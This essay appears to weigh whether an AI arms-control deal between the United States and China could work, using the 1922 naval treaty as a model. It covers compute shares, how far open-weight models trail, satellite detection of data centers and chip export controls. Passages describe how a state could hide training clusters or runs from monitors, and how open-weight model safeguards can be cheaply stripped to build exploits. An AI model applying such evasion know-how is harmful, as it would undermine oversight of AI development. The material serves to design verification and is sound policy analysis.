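An AI agreement would need, at a minimum, the states where someone could train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The American share is rising and reached 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but its chips are slower on average.

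Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about China. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into the country. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

Hughes based the tonnage ratio on existing strength. If computing power were divided the same way, China would get about 0.7 for every 5 allotted to the United States, far less than the 3 that upset Japanese officers. Chinese negotiators would surely propose a different measure, perhaps model quality, since China trails the United States by much less in models than in computing power.

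Other countries look minor compared with the United States and China. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China has three of the roughly sixty largest AI data centers and the United States dominates the rest. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, the two countries account for nearly all the training compute for frontier models in Epoch AI's database.

But even a small share of the world's AI computing power can be a lot of hardware. Liang puts the capacity of those sixty sites at about 12 million H100s, or 27 percent of the world's total, which implies a total of about 44 million. The 18 percent outside the United States and China would then be about 8 million. The largest training runs of 2025 needed around 100,000 H100s for two months. The 8 million could not immediately support eighty such runs, because they are scattered across many countries and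 buildings, and American companies own some of them. Still, third countries are minor because of choice and organization as well as a lack of chips.

### Companies with the hardware

The list of companies is longer but still manageable. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models, whose weights are private, and describes the market for open-weight models as far more crowded. Adding the six Chinese firms that Epoch AI treats as leading gives about ten companies. Direct bargaining among ten companies would involve 45 pairs, but it would be unnecessary if their governments could bind them to an agreement.

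Fewer companies own the hardware than this suggests. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. However, Epoch AI also thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading laboratories. Its owners use it for other work or rent it out, and some of them could start competing with those laboratories if they chose to, whereas a navy could not produce a battle fleet within a year by renting a shipyard.

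### Everyone with a copy

Nobody can count the people who can run downloaded weights. In a joint November report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), Republican chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar warn that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that do not disclose its origin. They compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which officials could at least find when Congress funded a $5 billion program to remove it.

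The chairmen investigated a few American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one of the models would take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's customized Chinese models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither company had paid the developers anything, so sales figures would not be a good measure of how widely American businesses use these models. The chairmen have a reason to stress the danger of Chinese models because they want to promote American alternatives, but these figures came from the companies.

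Copies also have dangerous abilities. The chairmen write that Zhipu, a Chinese developer also called Z.ai, released a model in 2026 that could build complete software attacks about as well as an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A user can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which a Zhipu model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users.

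An organization can have a model's weights without having the computing power to run it at scale. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand overwhelmed its computers within three days and it stopped taking new subscribers. Publishing the weights let other organizations run the model on their own machines. A person with one graphics card could not run it, but might not have to wait long for something comparable. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year or less.

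### How far open-weight models trail

The shorter this delay, the less time governments have before a new ability spreads from a leading laboratory to everyone else. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures it by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the delay keeps growing until someone releases a better open-weight model.

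In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute similarly compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models, using its own tests.

| Ability and source | Period | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| General, Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General, best Chinese model, Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days |
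| General, best American model, Raschka | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Hacking, AISI | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The general delay has hardly changed in a year. The delay in hacking seems to have shortened since 2025, but the two groups use different tests, so the small difference between July and October means little. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true delay longer.

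### Whether two governments would be enough

Lamberth and Scharre think AI is so widespread that many more parties would have to agree than in the Cold War, the historical precedent for a two-state agreement. They argue that arms control was easier then because only two superpowers had to agree, and once they had, others often followed. The superpowers could largely set aside the British, French and Chinese nuclear arsenals, which were much smaller than their own.

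The short delay in open-weight models is weaker support for their view than it looks. The leading developers in Raschka's comparison are Chinese and American, so the governments in a two-state agreement would have authority over them. The delay measures how soon outsiders receive an ability, which is little evidence of how soon they could produce it themselves. In 1922 the signatories promised not to sell or give away their warships. If the United States and China similarly prohibited the release of new weights, people elsewhere would keep the models they already had but lose their main source of better ones.

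Neither government is heading that way. China's cabinet has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence," and the House chairmen want American companies to offer competing open-weight models. But the chairmen also mention reports that China has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

Followers may also depend on leaders for training data. The chairmen accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own on them. To the extent that this explains how Chinese models keep up, a halt by the leaders would slow the followers too, because they would have no better outputs to copy.

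Time is a more serious problem for a two-state agreement. Suppose the two governments stopped all larger training runs at the 2025 level, while research elsewhere continued to cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use. At $40,000 for an H100, and ignoring buildings, power and staff, the hardware to match the halted frontier in two months would cost:

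| Years after the halt | H100s needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $4 billion |
| 1 | 33,000 | $1.3 billion |
| 3 | 3,700 | $150 million |
| 5 | 410 | $16 million |

A few governments and companies could afford the cost in the first row, and almost any government could afford the cost in the last. Progress might slow considerably without American and Chinese researchers, so the table is closer to a worst case. But more parties would still have to agree the longer the agreement lasted. The naval powers had a milder version of this problem, because a 35,000-ton battleship did not become cheap enough for Brazil to build.

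In an unrestrained race, rising costs could have the opposite effect. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs grow as quickly, fewer developers will be able to pay for them. Two governments could therefore have a good chance of halting frontier training for a few years, but would need more partners to sustain the halt. Even an agreement among all governments would come too late to contain the abilities of models whose weights anyone can already download.

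The trend in the open-weight delay will help to show how secure the two countries' lead is. If frontier training becomes much more expensive and the delay lengthens, a small group is pulling away. If the delay stays at three or four months despite the rising cost, the followers have found cheaper methods or are still learning from the leaders' outputs. American companies could help test which by shutting down the fraudulent accounts, since the delay should then grow if copying was the main reason it had stayed short. The clearest evidence that an agreement between two states would not be enough would be a developer in a third country training a model close to the frontier from scratch, without using American or Chinese weights or outputs.

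## Whether a violation can be seen in time

Even an agreement among all the right countries would fail if one of them could build in secret and finish before the others noticed. This was nearly impossible with battleships, because each one took a shipyard three years or more to build, in view of thousands of workers and passers-by.

### How navies checked one another's ships

Japan took nearly three and a half years to build the *Mutsu*, the battleship it refused to give up in 1921. The USS *Washington*, an American ship of similar size, was about three-quarters complete when work stopped in February 1922, after 31 months. For 26 of those months, its hull stood on a shipyard's launching ramp across the river from Philadelphia.

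Governments had several ways to follow each other's shipbuilding. Naval officers posted to embassies as attachés visited shipyards when their hosts allowed it and reported what they saw and heard. Legislatures voted publicly on money for ships. Annuals such as *Jane's Fighting Ships* listed the size and armament of every navy's vessels. Under the treaty, each signatory also reported to the others a new ship's weight, length, beam (width) and draft (how deep it sat in the water).

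These figures had to agree with one another, because a floating ship weighs as much as the water it pushes aside. In feet and tons:

weight = length × beam × draft × C ÷ 35

C is the share of a rectangular box, as long, wide and deep as the underwater hull, that the hull fills. A box with the *Washington's* dimensions (624 by 97.5 by 30.5 feet) would hold about 53,000 tons of seawater, at 35 cubic feet to the ton. The ship weighed 32,600 tons, so C was about 0.61. An attaché could estimate the length and beam from a photograph, so a government that declared a 45,000-ton battleship as a 35,000-ton one would have had to explain a hull that was visibly too big.

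### Overweight cruisers and the *Yamato*

Smaller lies were much less likely to be caught. A heavy cruiser 600 feet long and 68 feet wide sank about a foot deeper for every 800 tons added, so one that was 1,500 tons overweight sat less than two feet too low. The treaty limit excluded fuel, and such a ship could carry about 2,000 tons of it, so an observer on the quay could not tell whether the ship sat low because of extra armor or full tanks.

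Italy's *Zara* class displaced about 11,500 tons against a limit of 10,000, and Japan's *Myōkō* class about 11,000. Japan declared its later *Mogami* class at 8,500 tons, but those ships also displaced about 11,000. Designers sometimes misjudged weights, so some of the excess was accidental. The British got a close look at one of the Italian ships by luck in August 1936, when an explosion of aviation fuel sent the *Gorizia* into dry dock at Gibraltar. The dockyard could work out that the ship was well over the limit. Nothing came of the discovery. The treaty set no penalty and had four months left to run.

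Japan hid much more about the battleship *Yamato*. This broke no treaty, because Japan laid the ship down in November 1937, after the limits had lapsed. The navy screened the work from view and gave the 18.1-inch guns an official name that implied a bore of about 16 inches. American intelligence believed the guns were that size for most of the Second World War. But the other powers suspected that Japan was building something large. In February 1938 they asked it to promise to stay within 35,000 tons, and when it refused, they raised their own limit to 45,000. The *Yamato* displaced about 64,000. The other powers had noticed the ship more than three years before it entered service, but they underestimated its displacement by almost 20,000 tons.

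Rivals could count hulls, but a determined government could hide what was inside them. The treaties survived small lies about weight because an extra 1,500 tons made a cruiser somewhat better but didn't change the balance between fleets. In AI, the hidden qualities may matter more than the visible hardware.

### Sinking a battleship and deleting a model

The US Navy disposed of the *Washington* in November 1924 by using it as a target. It withstood torpedoes, bombs and explosives set off on board before two other battleships sank it with 14-inch shells. Their crews witnessed the sinking, and the ship could not be recovered.

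A developer cannot prove that it has deleted a model the way a navy could prove that it had scrapped a ship. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could watch an engineer erase every disk in a data center without knowing whether someone had copied the file a year earlier, because copying leaves the original unchanged. Destroying chips in front of witnesses would be closer to scrapping a ship, but a hidden copy of the model could still run on any suitable chips the inspectors had missed.

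### What outsiders can see of AI

Epoch AI locates data centers using satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. After news reports of Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They confirmed that they had found the data centers by comparing the buildings with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

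Epoch AI now covers 99 sites, which can supply 15.7 gigawatts to their computing equipment, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, can draw 1,246 megawatts and has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that its list covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten used a much lower figure, 15 percent, which was based on older data and a count of chips. Public researchers have therefore found perhaps half of the world's capacity without access to secret intelligence.

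Building a new site also takes long enough to give some warning. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, a little over half the time the *Mutsu* took to build. Estimates of what a site contains are rougher. Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI first estimated one Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts because its researchers had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

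Smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A site that large needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container. An automatic image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is thin evidence for such an important limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it comes from a single analysis.

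Nobody hid those sites on purpose, either. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that tried might be able to hide even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They expect thorough tracing of sales and deliveries to leave around a million chips unaccounted for. A hidden cluster might not need the power grid. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply.

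People may notice a hidden cluster that satellites miss, since it needs technicians, suppliers of specialized parts, and researchers who stop publishing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends rewarding whistleblowers and tracking chips from the factory, partly because both methods could still work if a developer spread its training across many small clusters.

Outsiders know even less about what the chips are doing. Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a site, and one site may run many jobs for different customers. A developer can also make a finished model more capable, without needing new buildings or chips, by letting it work longer on each problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such methods as a source of progress alongside larger training runs, and Daley warns that they can add new abilities without any new training run for a monitor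 to detect.

### How fast the detection limit loses its value

Algorithmic progress is also invisible from outside, and researchers disagree widely about how fast it shrinks the cluster a violator would have to hide. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds that the compute needed for a given result falls about 1.6-fold a year if the training data and model size stay the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold fall each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest estimate.

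The smallest cluster that satellites reliably find has about 10,000 chips. The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at each rate, for a cluster of that size to do what 100,000 chips do now.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Time until 10,000 chips match 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years |
| Study of 231 models | 2.7-fold | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1 year |
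| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest leaves out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress. Some of that data is generated by stronger models. A violator working alone during a halt wouldn't have access to such models, so the highest rates probably don't apply to it.

Small hidden clusters may also gain much less from new methods than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured improvement to two changes that help large training runs far more than small ones. These were the move to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny run by current standards, a decade of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain,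 compared with thousands-fold in large runs. But Epoch AI objects that the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusions about large runs extrapolate across another five orders of magnitude.

### What a year of secrecy would be worth

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. After m months the gain is:

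gain = 2^(m ÷ 3.6)

A battleship took three years to build. If it went unnoticed for the first year, it was still a hull without guns, and a rival who then spotted it had at least two years to respond. The time horizon of AI models grows about tenfold in one year and about a thousandfold in three, so an AI program that went unnoticed for a year might already be using models with ten times the time horizon.

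The doubling time seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10 percent. But there are good reasons to think a secret program would gain less than tenfold in a year.

A task's difficulty does not rise in proportion to its length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend in time horizons also describes the kind of work at which models have improved fastest. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautioned that other abilities may not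 have sped up.

More importantly, the trend comes from an industry that keeps buying more chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A secret program would have trouble adding chips without being noticed. If time horizons depended only on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, a year of secret work with fixed compute would lengthen them about 1.7-fold at Gundlach's rate of algorithmic progress, 3.9-fold at Epoch AI's and 5.2-fold at MIRI's.

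This calculation may overstate the chips' contribution, since, as Epoch AI notes, models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. It could also understate that contribution. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks algorithmic progress might be much slower if developers could not scale up training, since some new methods only help in larger runs.

AI that does AI research could make a violation harder to detect in time. Davidson estimates that the extra research labor from AI has already roughly doubled the speed of progress. A secret program could use its own models as researchers and so employ fewer people who might talk, but it would still have to run the models' experiments on its hidden chips.

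How long a violator is exposed to detection matters as much as how fast it gains an advantage. Suppose intelligence services have a 10 percent chance each month of noticing a violation. They would have a 99 percent chance of noticing a battleship before it was finished, a 92 percent chance of noticing a data center that took two years to build, and a 19 percent chance of noticing a two-month training run inside an existing data center. New data centers would therefore give the kind of long warning that the naval powers had, but new uses of existing ones would give hardly any. Daley writes that monitors have "information, not a warning" if they detect a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

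### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that watching the chips more closely can backfire, because the trade-off between assurance and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman described can worsen as each side responds to it. A government that fears exposure restricts the data it hands over, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country cite that uncertainty to demand stronger proof. Providing it takes more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first government more afraid of exposure. Because better analytical tools also uncover more secrets, improving them can leave fewer terms that both sides would accept.

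Daley's main example is the nuclear test ban. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept rather than a scientific finding. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. American opponents of a full ban were right that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity would send out a much weaker signal, but they could assume the conditions most favorable to a cheater and treat any remaining risk as disqualifying.

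AI companies already face a version of this problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access to evidence of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic had invited METR in and agreed with it in advance on what could stay secret, whereas China and the United States would be dealing with a rival's inspectors.

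Daley describes how the cycle could run but not how strong it would be. The naval powers escaped it. They did not weigh each other's cruisers, and they accepted some doubt about them because no likely amount of cheating would have decided a war. Governments could accept similar doubt about AI only if a hidden program would gain little before they found it. How much it would gain is partly a technical question that they could test before negotiating.

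### Tests that could settle it

Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments agreed on a comprehensive test ban. Daley wants the United States and China to test AI monitoring together on a much shorter cycle, perhaps starting with separate national exercises.

In the most useful trial, one team would hide clusters of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 chips, and another would look for them using only the tools available to a foreign government. The trial should record how many clusters the second team found and how long each search took. These results would replace the present evidence, which includes only four small sites that nobody was hiding.

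In a second trial, a team would start a forbidden training run inside a declared data center without telling the monitors. How quickly the monitors would need to detect it would depend on the limit. A week's delay would be tolerable for a run that takes two months, but too long to enforce the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, which a large cluster could reach within hours.

Monitors should also test what secrets their own data could reveal. Daley suggests having analysts try to extract secrets from the compliance records, combined with any other information they can find. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but not across a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state.

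How much a secret program could achieve is the hardest thing to measure. A government could test this by giving a strong research team a cluster with a fixed number of chips for a year, without access to outside models, and comparing its progress with the rest of the field. The cluster would have to be large, because existing experiments on scale are small. If the team gained little in the time it takes to find a cluster of that size, governments could rely on catching violators before they got far ahead. If the team kept pace with the frontier, governments would have to track chips from the factory, before anyone could hide them.

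## Armor plate, heavy guns and advanced chips as production bottlenecks

Governments can hope to track AI chips from the factory only because so few factories make them. A chokepoint is a production step that few suppliers can perform and that is slow to replicate. Building battleships involved several chokepoints, and in 1921 each of the three main naval powers had its own suppliers for all of them. The chokepoints for AI chips are mostly in the United States and countries that cooperate with it, so the US government can deny chips to China without limiting American laboratories.

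### What made a battleship hard to build

Armor for a ship's sides had to be hard enough in front to shatter a shell and tough enough behind not to crack. Steelmakers pressed or rolled an ingot of nickel-chromium steel into a plate a foot or more thick, packed carbon against one face and kept the plate in a furnace for two weeks or more. They then reheated that face and doused it with water to harden it, and if they found a fault at this late stage, they had to start again.

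A 16-inch gun weighed over 100 tons and was more than 60 feet long. Gunmakers assembled it from steel tubes, heating each outer tube so that it slid over the one inside and gripped it as it cooled. They needed forging presses, furnaces and lathes big enough for these parts. A turret, with its guns, armor and machinery, could weigh about 1,500 tons. It took as long to make as the hull, so navies had to order both at about the same time.

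Armor-piercing shells were also difficult to make. Hadfields, a Sheffield company, told the Admiralty in 1919 that its shells depended on thirty years of research, according to *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930*, a history based on company records. Ship size was another obstacle. In 1920 the Admiralty consulted four companies about new 45,000-ton battlecruisers. One of them, Vickers, could make the armor and guns but could not build a hull that big.

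The table lists the main suppliers in about 1921.

| | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy armor | Vickers, Armstrong, John Brown, Cammell Laird, Beardmore | Bethlehem, Midvale, Carnegie, and a new navy plant in West Virginia | Kure Naval Arsenal |
| Heavy guns | Vickers, Armstrong, Beardmore, Coventry Ordnance Works, the state factory at Woolwich | Naval Gun Factory in Washington, using forgings from private steelworks | Kure Naval Arsenal, Japan Steel Works |
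| Yards with orders for capital ships | Four private | Three private, four navy | Two private, two navy |

John Brown wanted its armor plant to produce 5,000 to 7,000 tons a year, and Cammell Laird's plant had handled about 6,000 tons a year before the war. In October 1921 John Brown received orders for 9,700 tons, its share of the armor for four battlecruisers, and expected the work to keep its plant busy for two years. If the other three makers got similar shares, one plant could armor about one battlecruiser every two years.

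In 1916, the US Congress authorized the navy's West Virginia plant to make at least 20,000 tons of armor a year, on top of what the three private companies could produce. Japan had fewer works but no longer depended on foreign ones. It had bought the battlecruiser *Kongō* from Vickers before the war, and by 1921 its own arsenals and yards were building four capital ships at once.

### How the building holiday wore down British industry

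The British Admiralty suspended its battlecruiser orders in November 1921, about a month after placing them, and in December Cammell Laird dropped a £250,000 plan to modernize its armor plant. Its chairman, William Hichens, had told shareholders the year before that the equipment was "useless for any other purpose." He wanted government help, so he had a reason to exaggerate, but later figures support his claim. By 1929 his company was making perhaps 200 tons of armor a year. John Brown's chairman said in 1930 that the Admiralty had ordered less than 50 tons the year before.

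The treaty was only one cause of the armor industry's decline. In 1920, when the navy had large wartime stocks and the government was planning for ten years of peace, John Brown announced that it had no further use for its armor department. The treaty then prevented the revival that the battlecruisers would have brought.

The Admiralty tried to keep the armor plants open. Hansard (1926), the record of parliamentary debates, shows a member of Parliament pointing out in November 1926 that one of the country's five plants could supply all the permitted cruisers until 1931. Under an agreement first signed in 1925, the makers promised to maintain their equipment and skilled staff, and the Admiralty promised to buy only from them. *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930* lists subsidies that year of £86,000 each for Vickers and Armstrong, £49,078 for John Brown and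 £41,365 for Cammell Laird.

Bridgeman, the minister in charge of the navy, denied in Hansard (1927) that he was paying for anything except armor he had ordered. This may be only a difference of wording, because he had explained in Hansard (1926) that every maker got a share of the orders, at prices that allowed for the high cost of small quantities.

This money preserved the plant, but mergers still reduced the number of armor makers from five to three by the end of 1930. Specialists had also dispersed and companies had lost their records, which worried the government's buyers more than the loss of workshops did.

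Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaties lapsed. *Planning and Profits* (2018), a history of British naval manufacturing, describes shortages of skilled workers and plant that year, with severe bottlenecks in large guns and armor. Newspapers had reported that Sheffield would supply 30,000 tons of armor for the navy's new ships, though the industry had recently made almost none. The navy bought some armor from Czechoslovakia. One of the two battleships, the *King George V*, took almost four years to complete. For a later battleship, the *Vanguard*, designers reused four turrets that the navy had kept since the First World War, because new ones would have taken too long to make.

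Still, the holiday probably explains the speed of British naval rearmament better than its size. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of the official history of British war production, treats money as the navy's main limit. Annual spending on naval equipment rose from £20.9 million to £82.9 million between the financial years ending in 1934 and 1939, but the Treasury kept refusing the larger fleet the Admiralty wanted. Finance ministers also argued that industry could not build so much, but they assumed that the government would not disturb civilian production. Capacity mattered more from 1936, when the government agreed to speed up the approved program and finish whatever industry could build in three years. *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments* (Packard, 2009) also challenges the usual story of decline, finding strengths as well as weaknesses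 in the British arms industry.

The decay of armor and turret production helped arms control, because a government that broke the holiday in 1930 would first have had to revive its supply, giving its rivals more warning. But it also made compliance riskier, because a country whose private firms had declined might restart more slowly than one that had kept its state arsenals busy.

### The chokepoints in AI chips

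An AI chip goes through several difficult steps, and one company dominates most of them:

- **Lithography.** A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The machine produces this by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, then directs it with mirrors in a vacuum, because air and glass absorb it. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier.
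- **Leading-edge fabrication.** A chipmaker repeats the printing, etching and coating for dozens of layers over several months. The hardest part is yield, the share of finished chips that work. TSMC leads by a wide margin.
- **High-bandwidth memory (HBM).** Stacks of memory chips beside the processor feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix of South Korea has led this market, with Samsung and the American company Micron making most of the rest.
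- **Advanced packaging.** This step joins the processor and memory on a shared base with extremely fine wiring. TSMC does most of it.
- **Accelerator design.** An accelerator is a processor specialized for calculations such as those in AI. Nvidia is the dominant designer.

No country, including the United States, controls every step of making advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes its EUV light sources in San Diego and buys its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. American export law covers many foreign products made with American technology, which gives Washington some power over ASML's machines and chips made in Taiwan. But China claims Taiwan, so the most important factories are in a place that the United States and China might go to war over, whereas no naval power got its armor from such a place.

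### American export rules in late 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022. In December 2024, BIS extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more types of equipment.

BIS loosened the policy in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, where before they normally refused them. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. Shipments of a given chip to China cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

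This cap somewhat resembles a tonnage ratio of 5 to 2.5, but it limits sales of particular products, not the total computing power either country may own. The United States set it alone, and American companies can buy as many chips as they like. BIS described the policy as consistent with maintaining American "technological superiority," which is nearly the opposite of what Hughes offered in 1921.

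In November 2026, the month of the Shenzhen summit, the US government moved to close a gap that had let Chinese companies rent abroad the advanced chips they could not import. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows it will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. It exempts systems that recommend products in online shops or posts on social media. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes guidance from May confirming that an older rule already covered exports to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

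The new rule also requires licenses to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies can import chips there without a license if they meet reporting requirements. Other changes make it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad.

"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, at one site or across linked sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is:

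12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At half their top speed, these chips would take 15 days to reach the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but about 21 years to match the largest training runs of 2025. The rule therefore seriously hinders Chinese frontier training abroad, but still allows much that a mutual halt would ban.

The rule also applies to chips that have already been exported. If a data center later starts serving large Chinese customers, it needs a license, even if nobody planned this when the chips were exported. Centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's claims about the legality of past arrangements contestable.

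The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to a press release from BIS (2026), so Bessent's department was tightening controls on China in the same month he announced the leaders' understanding on military AI.

### How far China has come

China can make AI chips without EUV machines. SMIC, its leading chipmaker, uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which raises costs and lowers yields. Many of those machines came from ASML, and Chinese companies are trying to replace them. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has begun producing its own advanced DUV machines for limited commercial use.

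China has trouble making lithography machines in quantity. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts its output at five a year, compared with 130 for ASML. Chinese toolmakers have done much better with machines for etching and coating wafers.

China is further from making its own EUV machines. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) describes a prototype light source from Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup. The company says 90 percent of the components are Chinese and it will have a commercial product in three to five years. The prototype's performance is far below what a factory needs, and a light source is only one part of an EUV machine. Experts doubt that China can develop a viable machine within the next decade.

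Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, one of the skeptics of China's EUV program, says that China claimed to have a DUV machine years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Li's report suggests that China's DUV program has nevertheless moved forward, so the doubts about EUV are better evidence of a long delay than of permanent failure. The number of Chinese machines working in commercial factories will be a better measure of progress than the number of prototypes.

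### Why denial comes more easily than mutual restraint

In 1921 the United States and Britain could not stop Japan from building battleships by withholding armor or guns, because Japan made its own. They needed Japan's agreement, and to get it they had to accept limits themselves. Brazil bought its battleships abroad, so they did not need its agreement. The treaty's signatories agreed not to sell Brazil their own warships or build it any ship above the treaty limits. China's position today is somewhere between Japan's and Brazil's, because it makes AI chips but has to buy, rent or smuggle the better ones.

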